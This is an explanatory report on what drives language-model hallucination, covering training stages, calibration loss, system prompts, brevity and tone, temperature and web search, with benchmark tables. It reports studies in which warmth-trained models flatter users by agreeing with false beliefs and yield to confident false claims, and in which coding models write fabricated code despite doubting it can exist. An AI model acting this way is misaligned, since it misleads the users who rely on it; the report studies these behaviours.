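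The same arrangement can produce a confident fabrication. Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name is familiar enough to activate the "known" features, which suppress the "can't answer" response even if the model never learned the titles of his papers. In that case, the model does what a base model would do and writes a plausible title. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes this as a refusal mechanism that "known entity" circuits override, "sometimes incorrectly".

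If this account is right, an assistant should be least likely to invent facts about complete strangers and celebrities, and more likely to invent them about people whose names appeared often in training but whose details did not. It would also mean that when a model correctly answers "I don't know" once, a user can't assume it will do so the next time it should.

Ferrando and colleagues found that chat models contain partial information about whether an answer will be wrong, even when they give it without a warning. They took questions that the chat models had answered and looked for internal features that differed between right and wrong answers. In a small Gemma chat model, the best feature separated the two with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same feature also responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text.

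### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

If assistants depend on recognising which facts they have learned, training can also weaken the link between that recognition and what they state. People who write example answers for a model usually write what is true without checking whether the model has learned it. When it hasn't, the example trains the model to state something it has no basis for.

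In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-M, a Google model, on closed-book questions and varied the share of answers that the model did not already know. It learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added errors, because by then the model had fitted mainly the answers it already knew.

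*FLAME* (2024), a study of factuality in assistant training, found the same problem in long answers such as biographies. One experiment used search results to write more accurate training examples, but the model trained on them became less accurate when it had to answer without search. The examples contained details new to the model, and it apparently learned to supply such details whether or not it had them. *FLAME* also attributes the problem to the reward stage, where raters tend to prefer longer and more detailed responses. It proposes training the model on its own answers to factual questions and adding a separate reward for accuracy.

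These results help explain why two assistants trained from the same base model can differ so much in how often they make things up. They also matter to people who fine-tune open-weight models on their company's documents. The model may learn some of what the documents contain, but it can become less reliable about everything else.

### Loss of calibration

The most consistent cost of assistant training is that the model's probabilities stop matching its accuracy. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They sort $N$ answers into $B$ groups by the model's confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each group:

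$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b)-\text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is one group of answers, $\text{acc}(S_b)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(S_b)$ is the model's average confidence in them. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its error is 20 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero, even if most of its answers are wrong.

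The *GPT-4 Technical Report* measured how closely the model's confidence matched its accuracy (its calibration) on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The calibration error was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the assistant. Exam scores barely changed, so GPT-4 had become much less well calibrated without losing knowledge.

Preference training plausibly causes this loss of calibration. Base training pushes a model towards calibration, but preference training rewards answers that people like, which does not require the model to spread its probability over several answers when it is unsure. The narrowing of variety described earlier is probably part of the same change.

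*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three pairs of base and assistant models on MMLU, grade-school science questions (ARC-Easy) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). It measured confidence both by the probability the model gave to its chosen answer relative to the alternatives and by asking the model to state the chance that its answer was right.

| Model and test (base → assistant) | Accuracy, % | Calibration error of probabilities, points | Calibration error of stated confidence, points |
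|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
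| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

The probabilities became less reliable in all nine comparisons, while stated confidence became more reliable in six. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount in four comparisons and fell in one. The paper's summary is that confidence grew without a matching gain in accuracy. This is fair for most of the comparisons but understates Mistral's 12-point gain on CommonsenseQA.

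Some of the improvement in stated confidence may be luck. The assistant version of Llama gave an average confidence of about 90% on every test, so it would look well calibrated on any test where it happened to score about 90%. Its confidence was close to its 82% accuracy on the easy science questions but far above its 68% accuracy on MMLU. The base version was underconfident on MMLU, stating about 48% confidence while getting 64% right.

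These results come from small models on multiple-choice tests that gave them no option to abstain. They still matter to developers who use a model's probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. A base model's probabilities are often a better guide for this, even when the assistant gives the better answer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the assistant's confidence without changing the assistant's weights. Someone who reaches a commercial assistant through an API can't do this unless the company that developed it also offers its base model.

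### Training to reason

Many recent assistants get further training to reason at length before they answer, mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Developers have reported mixed effects on factual accuracy. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 improved on SimpleQA, while OpenAI saw more hallucination in o3 than in its older reasoning model o1.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in the order of training. They compared reasoning models with the models they came from on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, both closed-book. Some of the reasoning models had learned by imitating long examples of reasoning, some from rewards alone, and some from imitation followed by rewards. These are results from comparisons with a base model:

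| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA accuracy, % | TriviaQA accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Imitation, then rewards | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Rewards only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Rewards only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
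| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation only | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation only | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence of imitation and rewards reduces hallucination, and that either stage alone tends to increase it. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. All four models trained with the full sequence improved on both tests, but only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with a base model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which is already an assistant. V3's base version was too expensive to run. For the smaller GLM model, the developer had not released the base version. Qwen3-32B was compared with itself with reasoning switched off, so its gain measures the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training.

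The tables report accuracy, which can fall because a model gives more false answers, abstains more often or gives no answer at all, so they don't fully answer the question in the title. Yao and colleagues found that in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's failed SimpleQA answers, the model repeated the same thought until it reached its length limit, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Such repetition is useless, but it misleads fewer people than a false answer does. In another 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's failures, the final answer contradicted the reasoning before it. These two problems leave more than three quarters of its failures unexplained.

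To measure calibration, the researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Calibration error fell from 14.6 to 12.0 points for GLM-4-Z1-32B, so loss of calibration isn't inevitable. For Qwen3-14B it rose from about 11 to 18.3 points, even though TriviaQA accuracy had gone up slightly. The model's confidence had become a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

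The comparison can't show which training stage was responsible, because the models also differ in data, size and length of training. Yao and colleagues used models that other groups had released. A proper test would start from one base model and change only the order of the stages.

### Training to sound warm

Training that has nothing to do with facts can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five existing assistants, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. They then tested the original and warmer versions on factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical problems.

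The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to agree when a user stated a false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Versions trained in the same way to sound cold did not show this decline, so the warmth seems to be responsible rather than the extra training itself.

The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They retained the knowledge but were less likely to state facts that a user might not want to hear. A developer who checked only the standard scores would have missed the problem. Switching from the app to the API would not remove it, because training built the warmth into the model's weights.

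## How far do the system prompt and sampling settings change the error rate?

Changing only the instructions can change a model's error rate by 20 percentage points or more when the user's message contains something false. Instructions have a much smaller effect on whether the model recalls a fact correctly. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, has little effect in either case.

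### What a system prompt can supply

The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024 contains most of the instructions related to accuracy. It includes the current date and the date the model's knowledge was last updated, April 2024. Without both dates, a model is more likely to describe the most recent developments in its training data as the latest available.

If a user asked for information that was unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet, the prompt also required Claude to end its reply with a warning that it might hallucinate. These are roughly the one-off facts that the singleton rate counts. Claude did not have to abstain, so a user who asked for the little-known chemist's birthday could still get an invented date followed by a warning. The warning also depended on Claude recognising that the chemist was obscure.

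Another instruction required Claude to say, whenever it cited a book or paper, that it had no search engine or database and that the user should check the citation. A developer who demands sources from a model without search may get invented ones, because the model can't look anything up.

The same prompt specified length and tone. The model was to give thorough answers to complex questions and concise ones to simple questions, with an offer to elaborate.

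A system prompt can add only the knowledge written in it. Anthropic's prompt for the Claude 4 models stated who had won the 2024 American presidential election, so those models could answer that question even if their training data didn't include the result. This works for a handful of important facts, but a prompt can't list every fact a user might ask about, such as the birthday of every chemist. For everything else, the prompt can only influence how the model uses the knowledge it already has.

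### Short answers to false questions

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, measured the effect of length instructions with its Phare benchmark. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 assistants with questions based on satirical articles and similar material. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the election. In a sample wrong answer, a model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two governments. A model passed if it did not present the satire as fact, for example by replying that it knew of no such plan.

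In 430 of the 876 samples, the model received either no system prompt or a neutral one, such as an instruction to answer the user's questions. In the other 446, the system prompt asked for a brief answer. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation, by up to 20%, in 11 of the 17 models. These included GPT-4o and all three Claude models.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, attributes the drop to lack of space. A model needs more words to point out the false premise, explain the error and supply the right information than to accept the premise. This is probably only part of the explanation, since "no such plan exists" would have passed in four words. A request to answer "in a few words" may also imply that a short answer exists, much as the word "Answer:" leads a base model to supply a date.

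The finding concerns questions based on false premises, so it doesn't show that brevity makes a model worse at simple factual questions, such as naming a capital city. Three of the tested models also judged the answers by majority vote, though Giskard checked samples of their verdicts by hand.

Phare also tested the user's tone. The researchers presented false or controversial claims tentatively ("Could it be true that..."), confidently or very confidently, sometimes with an appeal to a clever teacher or to friends at prestigious universities. More confident wording significantly reduced the rate at which 10 of the 17 models rejected the claims, by up to 15%. The two weaknesses often occurred separately:

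| | Affected by a confident tone | Not significantly affected by tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected by brevity** | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 (0324), Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| **Not significantly affected by brevity** | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, the earlier DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

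A developer therefore can't assume that a model that stays accurate with insistent users will also stay accurate under a word limit. The user's tone is part of the message, so it affects the answer whichever product layers are present.

All 17 were older models that answered without reasoning first. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes Giskard's later round, which added reasoning models and newer flagships such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newest flagships were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim when a user stated it explicitly, but no better when it was hidden in a leading question. Berenstein gives no separate figure for the effect of brevity, so its size in newer models is unknown.

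### Telling a model to be careful

A cautionary instruction can greatly improve results on the same kind of problem. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. Each model received every case three times, once with default settings, once with an added cautionary prompt, and once with the temperature set to zero, which produced 5,400 outputs in total. The researchers counted an output as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

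On average, the six models elaborated on fictitious medical details in 66% of cases by default and 44% with the caution. GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. Because the reminder contains no medical knowledge, a model that stops elaborating on a fictitious disease after reading it must already have had some basis for doubting the disease or have become more doubtful about everything.

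The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because every case contained a falsehood. A model that questioned every unusual test result would have scored perfectly but been of little use to a doctor. The 66% also doesn't estimate how often these models mislead doctors in practice, since few real records contain an invented disease.

*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, later tested GPT-5. According to a vendor summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases without the cautionary prompt and 7.67% with it. If these second-hand figures are right, GPT-5 hallucinated more than GPT-4o without the prompt and much less with it. The error rate of a newer model that follows instructions more closely may depend more on whether its prompt includes the right instruction.

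### Requests that sound routine

The wording of the user's request can have a similar effect to a system prompt. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named software packages that don't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The researchers put each request into one of ten frames, such as a question from a learner or a task for a company's internal documentation. Overall, the models produced fabricated code for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining answers were acceptable, for example because the model corrected a misspelled package name.

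| Frame of the request | Share of responses that were hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Modernising a service | 63% |
| Bare command | 58% |
| "My tech lead asked me to..." | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline..." | 52% |
| "Quick question, how do I...?" | 44% |
| "I'm learning [the language]..." | 43% |

Results were worst for requests that sounded like approved, routine work and best for questions from a person. Requests that included pressure from a deadline or a boss fell in between. The documentation frame and the two question frames differed by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34).

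That interval is wide because each request appeared in only one frame, so the documentation and learner frames contained different tasks. The order of the frames stayed the same when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of task, which makes it less likely that the documentation frame just had harder tasks. A stronger test would run every task in every frame.

The differences between tasks were larger than those between frames. The models invented content for 94% of requests that named a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package, and for 14% of those that recognisably misspelled a real package. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%.

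The models might be able to refuse more often without becoming useless. They refused only one of 1,547 requests that had a solution. In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model noted that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Instructing the models to stop at that point might prevent some of these errors, but the experiment did not test this.

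This matters for raw access because software often sends a model bare commands or requests that resemble internal work, while a person using a chatbot is more likely to ask a question. Errors can also do more harm when no one reads the output, since an attacker can publish malicious code under a package name that models tend to invent.

### Facts the model already has

All these experiments gave the model something false to accept or reject. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested plain recall instead. They asked small models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families thousands of trivia questions, six times each, with three worked examples before each question. If a model answered a question correctly all six times, they treated it as knowing the answer. They then asked it those questions again with different instructions and a single worked example, and counted how often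 it got them wrong.

| Instructions | Wrong on known TriviaQA questions | Wrong on known Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic: an ordinary request, or a careful prompt that forbids speculation | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful: be completely accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona: for example, a hesitant user | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob: a weak student who only needs to pass, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

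Asking for complete accuracy did not prevent the errors. When told to be factual, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean, although it had correctly answered "Indian Ocean" before. The difference between the realistic prompts and the Alice-and-Bob prompt, which seemed likely to cause errors, was only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points across the three models.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the instructions themselves. The researchers had selected questions that the model always got right, so any change could only lower the score. The number of worked examples also fell from three to one. But the rows can be compared fairly with each other because they all used one example. That comparison shows that the content of the instructions mattered little on average.

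The kind of instructions affected which questions a model got wrong. Of the questions a given model got wrong under at least one of two kinds of instructions, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. A developer who rewrites a prompt to fix one wrong answer may therefore break another that was right, with little change in the overall score.

Simhi and colleagues also found that 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. They tried several ways of getting models to catch their mistakes. On these high-certainty errors, prompts such as one asking the model to reflect on its answer did worst, while classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better. A user can run such a classifier on downloaded weights, but not through an API that returns only text.

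The small effect here is consistent with the large ones elsewhere, because a caution can get a model to question a premise or decline to answer but doesn't improve its memory. The main experiments in *HACK* used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and cut each answer off after five tokens, leaving little room to hedge. On TruthfulQA, the helpful prompt likewise worked mostly by getting GPT-3 to decline.

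### How instructions move a model towards invention

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect of instructions inside the assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, its internal activity. The researchers tried to find a direction in that activity that corresponds to a tendency to make things up.

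They began with a written description of the trait. From this, another language model wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, one that encouraged invention and one that discouraged it, as well as questions likely to reveal the difference. The model under study answered the questions many times under both kinds of prompt. A judge model scored each answer for hallucination, and the researchers kept only those that matched their prompt. They then averaged the internal activity over the words of each answer and subtracted one group from the other:

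$$v=\bar a_{\text{invents}}-\bar a_{\text{does not invent}}$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{invents}}$ is the average activity in answers written under the encouraging prompts, and $\bar a_{\text{does not invent}}$ is the average under the discouraging ones. The difference $v$ is the persona vector for hallucination.

To check that the vector affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity while it was answering, without changing the prompt. The model then made more things up. Simhi and colleagues instead pushed models towards the activity typical of correct answers, which corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions the model had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had never got right.

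Chen and colleagues then measured how far system prompts alone move a model along the vector. They wrote a series of prompts that ran from strongly discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it. For each one, they took the activity $a$ at the last token before the reply began and computed its position along the vector:

$$\text{position}=\frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This position correlated with how strongly the trait appeared in the answer, at 0.75 to 0.83 across the traits they studied, which also included sycophancy and "evil". The system prompt had therefore shifted the model towards or away from invention before it began its answer. This is more direct evidence for the earlier idea that the surrounding text selects a kind of author for the model to imitate.

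The correlation comes largely from the difference between prompts that openly encourage a trait and prompts that openly discourage it. It was weaker among answers to prompts of the same type, and the researchers warn that the method may miss subtle changes. The experiment explains how instructions could affect hallucination, but no product's system prompt asks for made-up facts, so the results can't be used to estimate how much an ordinary request for a friendly tone or a short reply affects it.

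### Temperature

The temperature $T$ changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software picks one. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, the adjusted probability is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely options more likely, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. A higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely options.

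Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. It will give the right answer 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time at zero. If it starts at 40% instead, that falls to 31% at 0.5 and to nothing at zero. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces errors when the right answer is already the more likely one, and increases them when it isn't. For the unknown chemist, the model at zero repeats whichever date is slightly more probable, with no better chance of being right.

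Omar and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero didn't significantly improve results on their medical cases. Dasu and colleagues ran 16 of their 17 models at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain most of the invented code. The exception was MiniMax-M2.7, which never finished reasoning at that setting.

*HACK* collected six answers to each question, one at temperature zero and five at 0.5, which give a rough idea of how often sampling matters. The model was right every time or wrong every time on about 95% or more of the questions, so a different sample could have changed the result for only 3% to 5%. Sampling can cause more errors in long answers and at higher temperatures, because one badly chosen word can lead the model to complete a false sentence.

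A very low temperature also has drawbacks. According to *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, it may lead a model to list the most probable diagnoses and overlook rare ones, while a high temperature increases the risk of implausible ones. A very low temperature also hides uncertainty. A user who asks for the chemist's birthday ten times at a temperature of 1 will probably get several dates and realise that the answers are unreliable. At zero, the ten answers will usually agree, and the user could mistake this for evidence that the date is right.

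### Sending no system prompt

No published experiment appears to compare a chatbot's own system prompt with an empty one on the same factual questions. Phare comes closest, because one of its four neutral conditions had no system prompt, but Le Jeune and colleagues combine the results from all four. Anyone could run this test with Anthropic's published system prompts by sending the same questions through the API with and without the prompt, with search off both times. Results from OpenAI's API would be harder to interpret because it may add a hidden prompt.

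Without that test, the likely effect can only be inferred from the separate experiments, and it could go either way. Sending no system prompt removes the date, the training cutoff and any instruction to admit uncertainty or question what the user says. The Mount Sinai results suggest that losing a well-targeted warning could raise the error rate substantially when questions contain false details. But sending no system prompt also removes any request for brevity, any persona and any instruction to agree with customers. Anthropic's 2024 prompt for Claude contained both a warning about hallucination and a preference for concise answers, so its net effect on accuracy isn't obvious from its text.

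The API user can choose which of these to put back. The date and a one-line caution are easy to add. A developer who needs short replies could have the prompt allow longer ones when a question contains a false premise, then test it on both true and false premises to check that the model doesn't also dispute the true ones.

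## What happens to the error rate when web search is switched off?

Models usually make more errors when researchers ask them the same questions with web search off instead of on. The increase ranges from less than one percentage point, for some models on well-known concepts, to more than 50 points, for one model that had to cite its sources on research and medical questions. A developer using an API can restore the date and a caution with two lines of text, but no prompt can replace a search engine.

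### Rare and recent facts

If a single web page gives a little-known chemist's birthday, a model with search can find the page and copy the date, but without search it must have memorised it. Search adds almost nothing for the capital of France, because that fact appears so often in training data.

A simple formula shows how the benefit depends on what the model already knows. Suppose it answers a share $k$ of questions correctly from memory. Search supplies the right answer to a share $r$ of the remaining questions, but misleads the model on a share $m$ of those it would have got right. The gain in accuracy from search is then

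$$\text{gain}=r(1-k)-mk$$

For obscure facts, $k$ is close to 0 and the gain is close to $r$, the chance that search finds the answer. For famous facts, $k$ is close to 1, so search can correct very few answers but can still make correct answers wrong. If a model already gets 99% of a set of facts right, search can add at most one percentage point, and misleading the model on 1% of the facts it knows would cancel nearly all of that gain.

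Recent facts pose a different problem, because a model can't have memorised anything that happened after its training cutoff, however famous the event. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) lists a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The model's own knowledge was therefore more than ten months out of date at release.

Outdated facts may also be harder for a model to detect than missing ones. An unfamiliar name can lead an assistant to decline, but if a company has changed its chief executive since the training cutoff, the old name is still familiar, so the model will probably give it.

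### The same questions with search on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default but that many API queries don't use it. OpenAI therefore tested its models with and without browsing on two public sets of prompts. LongFact prompts call for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore prompts call for biographies of notable people.

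To grade the answers, OpenAI had its o3 model list every relevant factual claim in a response. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims with a browsing tool, ten at a time, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the resulting rates per claim in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong without search. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% right for the same model with search, which leaves at most 4.9% wrong. They also ran their own test, HalluHard, with search on and off.

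The table gives each error rate in percent, first with search and then without it:

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore | SimpleQA | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7 → 1.1 | 0.8 → 1.4 | 1.0 → 3.7 | at most 4.9 → 40 | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 3.7 | – | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 2.1 → 7.8 | – | – |
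| o3 | 4.5 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 7.9 | 5.7 → 24.2 | – | – |
| o4-mini | 3.1 → 2.3 | 4.1 → 9.6 | 5.1 → 37.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | – | – | – | – | 38.2 → 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | – | 30.2 → 60.0 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column, because each column measures errors differently. SimpleQA's error rate is per question, while HalluHard's is an average of per-claim rates from three subjects and a per-response rate from a fourth.

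The three OpenAI columns support the idea that search matters most for rare facts. Many sources explain a broad concept, whereas a biography is full of dates, places and job titles that a model can't work out from anything else. When o4-mini lost search, its error rate fell slightly on concepts but rose by 5.5 points on objects and 32.6 points on biographies. The results come without margins of error, so the fall on concepts could easily be chance. So could any difference of less than a point, since the grader makes mistakes too.

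o3 and o4-mini made errors at about the same rate on biographies when they had search, but o4-mini did much worse without it. Smaller models can store fewer facts, so a developer who chooses one to save money may depend more on search.

Besides size, the effect of losing search depends partly on how a model responds when it lacks a fact. gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, yet without search gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate on biographies was a tenth of o4-mini's. A model can make fewer false claims by leaving out low-confidence details, and on SimpleQA gpt-5-thinking-mini also declined to answer far more often. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, got 5.6% of its FActScore claims wrong without browsing, about the same as o3 with browsing.

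SimpleQA shows a much larger change for gpt-5-thinking than FActScore does. Its questions are hard, and each asks for a single fact, so a model can't substitute another fact that it is more likely to get right. In the formula above, $k$ is 0.55, so search must have supplied at least 89% of the answers the model lacked for the score to reach 95.1%. The score can't go much higher, because about 3% of the test's own answers are estimated to be faulty. However, the score with search is second-hand, and Fan and colleagues don't describe how the model searched.

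Hardly any of these questions concern recent events. SimpleQA is limited to questions whose answers should not change over time, and the research papers and medical guidelines behind HalluHard date from 2023 or earlier. For questions about this month's news, switching off search therefore probably raises the error rate more than the table shows.

### Why 9.6% and 47% don't belong together

The two hallucination rates often compared for GPT-5, 9.6% with browsing and 47% without, don't show the effect of browsing, because they come from different questions and count different things. Both are real results for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5 that answers most ChatGPT questions.

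The 9.6% is the share of claims with a minor or major error, which OpenAI measured with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The 47% is the error rate per question on SimpleQA, which consists of deliberately hard questions. When a user asks for help with a recipe, by contrast, the answer is full of easy claims, most of which are true with or without search.

Making the same mistake with a different pair of tests gives the opposite result. Without browsing, gpt-5-main got only 0.8% of its claims wrong on LongFact's concept questions. Comparing that with the 9.6% could suggest that switching search off removes eleven twelfths of the errors. Both numbers are claim rates, but they still come from different tests.

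A valid comparison would need the same prompts with browsing on and off. OpenAI shows results for everyday conversations only with browsing on, and its browsing-enabled chart for LongFact and FActScore leaves out gpt-5-main, the model behind the popular comparison. The charts therefore don't show how turning browsing off changes the error rate for that model or for everyday conversations.

The 9.6% is also less exact than it looks, because people who checked a sample of claims agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was testing its own models.

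### Google's FACTS scores

A similar problem affects the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) used to compare 15 leading models. One of its four parts, Parametric, is a closed-book test. Another, Search, gives the model a web search tool. The other two test whether models interpret images correctly and keep to a supplied document.

The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* gives the scores for two models:

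| Model | Search, % correct | Parametric, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 55.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 7 points higher on the Search part than on the Parametric part, and GPT-5 scores 22 points higher. These gaps probably understate the benefit of search, because the two parts contain different questions. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* describes the Parametric questions as similar to trivia, while the Search part requires a model to retrieve and combine live information. According to The Decoder, the Search questions concern topics that are absent from the training data or need specific details. Without search, a model would probably score far lower on those questions than it does on the trivia.

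Comparing the models within each column is fairer, because both answered the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro leads by about 21 points when answering from memory and by about 6 with search. The narrower gap is consistent with the o3 and o4-mini results on biographies. Models that differ a lot when answering from memory can perform much more alike with search.

Another weakness of closed-book scores is that a model may have seen the test questions in training. VentureBeat reports that Google released 3,513 examples publicly and that Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, holds a private set to guard against this.

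### HalluHard

SimpleQA is now too easy for the best models with search to reveal much about them, and LongFact is close to that point even without it. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be harder and closer to the way people use chatbots for professional work. It has 950 opening questions, which experts in each subject reviewed:

- The 250 legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, with 50 more based on past California bar exams.
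- The 250 research questions draw on the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.
- The 250 medical questions are based on published guidelines, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.
- The 200 coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

Each question starts a three-turn conversation, in which another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an added instruction for the model under test to support its factual claims with citations in the text.

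For the first three subjects, an automatic judge extracts individual claims and their citations from the answers. It then searches for each cited source, fetches the full text where it can, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one of the paper's examples, a model cites SimpleQA correctly but describes it as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper says that answers should stay the same over time. A check that the reference exists would pass this claim, and only someone who read the source would notice the error.

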